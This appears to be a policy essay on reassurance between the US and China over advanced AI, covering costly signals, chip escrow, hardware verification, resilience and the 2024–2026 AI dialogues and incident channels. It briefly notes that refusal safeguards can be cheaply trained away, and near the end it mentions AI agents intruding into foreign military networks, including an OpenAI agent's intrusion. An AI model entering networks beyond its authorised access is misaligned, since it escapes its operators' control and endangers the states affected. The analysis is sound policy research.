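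Promises about future behaviour are the hardest to make credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other powers that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in one might attack, so the United States would be safer if the rival trusted its intentions. They therefore present restraint as self-interest rather than a favour to adversaries. During the Cold War, American planners likewise sometimes designed nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

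Most of these proposals concern the US government, although private companies develop most American AI. Foreign governments may not distinguish much between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A rival learns very little from a promise that a state loses nothing by making or breaking, since a state planning to dominate others would make it too. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from political scientist Kai Quek. The signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects the amount.

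| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state pays nothing | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Money already spent on making AI systems obey limits |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | The continuing cost of that research |
| Reducible cost | Now | The state recovers some of the cost | Valuable property left with a third party |

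Sunk costs and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint. Suppose that dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 30. A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 30 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rivals afterwards. The aggressive government would therefore send any signal that the restrained one would, and raising the cost would deter the restrained one first.

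A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful because a government that keeps its word never suffers it. In the example, a penalty above 100 would restrain even an aggressive government, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. But a penalty that large would be hard to find. Audience costs are probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it, and a state that dominated the world would have less to fear from foreign opinion.

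### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest name two obstacles that any such measure has to overcome. The first is that power will shift. A penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that advanced AI has made far richer and stronger. The second is that intentions may change. Standard signalling models assume that a government's aims stay fixed, but great power may change the people who hold it, and elections replace leaders, so a rival that trusts the current president still has to worry about the next one.

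Their proposal to put computer chips in escrow shows how hard it is to overcome both. In escrow, a third party holds property that the owner loses by breaking an agreement. Money would be a poor choice, because the United States would eventually want it back and could wait until then to attack. Chips avoid this problem because the United States could use them remotely while they stayed in escrow. It could house a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise not to attack a rival.

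The escrow does more good by taking away the means of attack than by imposing a penalty. An aggressive American government might value domination at 100, the chips at 30 and a failed attempt at −50, and expect to succeed 90 per cent of the time. The attempt would be worth 85 on average, or 55 after the loss of the chips, so the penalty alone would not deter it. But if the AI systems running on those chips were essential to the attack, losing them might cut the chance of success to 40 per cent. The attempt would then be worth −20 on average, including the loss of the chips.

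That protection would weaken if the United States built enough chips at home. The United States might also use its new power to recover the hosted chips by force. Patell and Guest point out that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

The arrangement works better when intentions change. A new president can disown a predecessor's vow in one speech but would inherit chips that were already abroad. Replacing them would take time, and rivals might notice. However, the host's intentions could change too. The host might seize the chips during an unrelated dispute or under pressure from China, and the United States would then have a new reason for a confrontation. Patell and Guest accept that escrow on this scale is far outside anything Washington would consider today, and that it is not obvious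 that Washington should consider it.

An automatic penalty would need no host. For example, a switch could cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected that the United States had struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy could disable the American data centres by faking evidence of a first strike.

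### Taking the option away

A state could also try to make domination impossible instead of unattractive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities most useful for attacking other countries, or systems that refuse to help with such an attack even when their own government asks.

Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A rival would also need to know that no other powerful system existed in secret. Even a system that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Developers could try to make each generation of systems pass the restriction on to the next, but a restriction that nobody could remove would be dangerous if it turned out to be a mistake.

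Weapons may be easier to restrict than general-purpose AI. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner is attacked. It would have to detect whether an attack had begun, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to feed it false information. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would need only to track its own location. Either weapon would reassure a rival only if it made up a large part of the arsenal and the owner was not secretly building unrestricted replacements.

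Some measures need no new technology. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike and on prompter notice of covert operations. The wording would matter. A bill proposed in 2014 defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which might last only hours and involve no soldiers. New rules for such weapons could also alarm a rival, which might infer that the United States was about to have them.

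Intentions can change, and regular diplomacy helps by giving the rival fresh evidence of them at each meeting. It also lets American officials find out whether anyone believes their promises, which they might otherwise learn too late.

### How much reassurance would be enough?

Patell and Guest doubt that these measures could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy its adversaries. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival with realistic doubts that this would happen.

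Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy the Chinese state. Together, these imply a 12 per cent risk that the United States would destroy the Chinese state. If China would attack only when that risk exceeded 10 per cent, American restraint would have to lower the 40 per cent figure only to 33 per cent. If China was already sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, restraint would have to lower it to 10 per cent. It therefore makes sense to start reassuring rivals early, while they still have doubts. Reassurance may need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up.

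Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening another country's existence, so their proposal covers less than a rival would want. A Chinese government that believed such a promise could still expect a much stronger United States to dictate terms over Taiwan or trade. If it cared enough about those issues, it would have a motive for preventive war.

### Checking an agreement

The two governments could also agree to limit AI development, but each would want to know whether the other was complying. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but too much access would reveal secrets that would help their own side in a war. *Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) argues that this problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features. The same data centre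 can train a tutoring program and a hacking tool, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart might learn how to build both.

Hardware could reduce the dilemma by reporting whether a rule was kept without revealing much else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips each paired with a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor can limit what the chip does and verifiably report what it has done, which might include confirming that a training run stayed below an agreed size. The device would disable itself if someone tried to break in.

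Neither government would trust a processor the other had designed alone. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the device together, or each supply a processor, with the device locking if the two processors gave different results. An international body would watch the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres.

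Inspectors would also take random devices apart. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would therefore run a serious risk of discovery, because it would need to tamper with many chips. The inspections would be less likely to catch a state copying a powerful model out of the system, which might require compromising only one device.

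The longer such an agreement lasts, the faster a defector could advance, the same weakness Gan found in pauses. The temptation to defect depends largely on how long a head start the defector would get.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which the chips only verify what their owners do from agreements in which the chips enforce a shared set of rules. Enforcement should give a defector a smaller head start. If the chips only verify, a state that left the agreement could use all its chips for forbidden work the same day. It would gain a month if the others took that long to notice and restart their own programmes. If the chips enforce the rules, the state would first have to defeat the chips' enclosures or make new chips. If that took six months and its rivals noticed after two, they would have four months to respond before it gained anything.

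Hidden chips would make little difference unless there were many of them. A secret stock equal to 5 per cent of a state's registered chips would need a year to do what the registered chips could do in about 18 days.

But built-in rules would also bind the states that kept the agreement. If one state secretly disabled the limits on its own chips, the others would need a way to lift theirs quickly. The chips could unlock automatically on evidence of a violation, but then a false alarm would restart the race. And if one side found a way to restrict the other's chips, it could switch them off at the start of a crisis, giving it a first-strike advantage that does not exist today. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a deliberate flaw in the processor could allow this, which is one reason they would not let either side build the other's processor alone. They find that comprehensive agreements could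 be stable under reasonable assumptions, though their model is simple and the hardware may take years to develop.

### Making an attack pointless

A government can make itself safer without anyone else's agreement by ensuring that an attack on it would achieve little. Mazarr's alternative to mutual sabotage combines restraint on both sides with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy takes its name from the Cold War expression "ride out". A force that could ride out a nuclear attack could still respond afterwards, so its commanders did not have to fire at the first warning.

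Resilience can make a preventive attack less attractive. In the earlier example, leaders would attack only if the risk of causing a nuclear war was below 12 per cent. If the rival dispersed its data centres, cutting the attack's chance of success from 40 to 10 per cent, that limit would fall to 3 per cent. If the worried state also protected its own missiles and networks well enough to halve the danger of domination, the limit would fall to 1.5 per cent.

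A state in the lead therefore benefits when its rival feels secure. By this reasoning, the United States should want China's nuclear forces to be able to survive an attack, much as Schelling thought one partner might buy the other a padlock. Congress is unlikely to pay for Chinese missile shelters, but the United States could avoid weapons and sensors that would mainly be useful for destroying China's deterrent.

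Protecting data centres from attack can make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips more easily in a few large buildings than in hundreds of small or underground ones, and a government that buried its data centres might appear to be preparing to break the agreement. Registering every protected site would help, but it would also give a rival a list of targets.

Resilience would not solve the commitment problem either. A state that could no longer stop its rival's programme would still be growing weaker, and might use force over another issue while it could. Mutual restraint would address the fear of decline more directly, but each government would prefer the other to go first. This would be less of an obstacle if AI advances in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, because a state that held back briefly would lose little. If one breakthrough could decide the contest, even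 a short delay would look dangerous.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have so far done much more to improve communication than to make binding promises. The United States and China made their first shared commitment on military AI in Lima in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the statement took a year of "grinding diplomacy". It covers the final decision but not the software that might warn of an attack or recommend a response, and neither side can check whether the other complies.

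The two governments went further on communication in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an arrangement for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed it in Washington a few days later. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes.

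The Chinese version is nearly the same. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI". It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. That memorandum could matter more than the AI channel in a case like the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, where officers had to act on a report about a vessel at sea.

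Both governments also committed themselves to a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that American and Chinese officials have often understood differently.

The channel's practical details are missing. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. An investor interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way to give rapid warning of serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not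 specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the understanding. In the first, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation" would begin without a person. The second version is narrower and would allow a general to approve an offensive but leave thousands of targeting choices to software.

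The official Chinese account does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports Trump as saying that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

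TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is best treated as one official's account of a conversation. It may still be useful because Chinese officials can now remind their American counterparts of what Bessent said. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

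Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Sky News Arabia reports they are due to meet. Xinhua reports that in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. That plan could include definitions for the AI channel. An agreement to limit AI itself is much less likely. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

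### What hotlines can and cannot do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's actions clearer and accidents less likely to escalate. They do not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement. They can succeed in reducing misunderstanding and escalation without solving the commitment problem.

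The Cold War gives some reason to think that direct communication can make misunderstandings less dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's final acceptance to save time. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the aircraft were joining Israel's war against Egypt.

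Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 and the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 as models for AI. The 1971 agreement was more specific than anything the United States and China have announced. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of signs of interference with missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar clause for AI could cover any agent from one country that entered the other's military or nuclear networks, whatever its developer intended.

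Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter called false. A hotline also would not have helped Stanislav Petrov much in 1983, because he had only minutes to judge a warning and the United States would have had every reason to deny a real attack.

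The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to seatbelts for a speeding driver, arguing that the channels might encourage the United States to operate closer to China's coast. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) takes its title from that objection. If China sees the risk of an accident as a useful restraint on American patrols, it will not answer calls just because the phone line is better.

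AI accidents may give China more reason to answer American calls, since a Chinese AI agent could just as easily break into an American network. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* examines the talks about encounters at sea that the two armed forces have held since 1998, and finds that such dialogues can last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some benefit for both sides. China nevertheless suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel could close in the same way when it was most needed.

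Existing communication lines between the United States and China would probably not be enough. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, lists weaknesses in their speed, technical expertise, procedures and ability to keep working in an emergency. For example, a diplomat who answers a call may not know what a model's weights are or whether someone has stolen them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two countries to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Regular exercises with invented incidents would also show whether both sides see the same event as an emergency.

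A message is most valuable when it arrives before the other side has found the problem. Suppose that 30 per cent of intrusions by American AI agents into Chinese networks were deliberate. Beijing would learn almost nothing from a denial issued after it discovered an intrusion, because Washington would deny a deliberate attack too. But if Washington gave early warning of 60 per cent of accidents and only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, a warning would lower the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent.

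A government's failure to warn would then look more suspicious than it does now. With the same figures, an intrusion that Beijing discovered without warning would have about a 50 per cent chance of being deliberate, so an honest government could look guilty only because it had not yet heard about the accident. For the channel to work, both governments would have to make their developers report such incidents within hours, much sooner than OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion.
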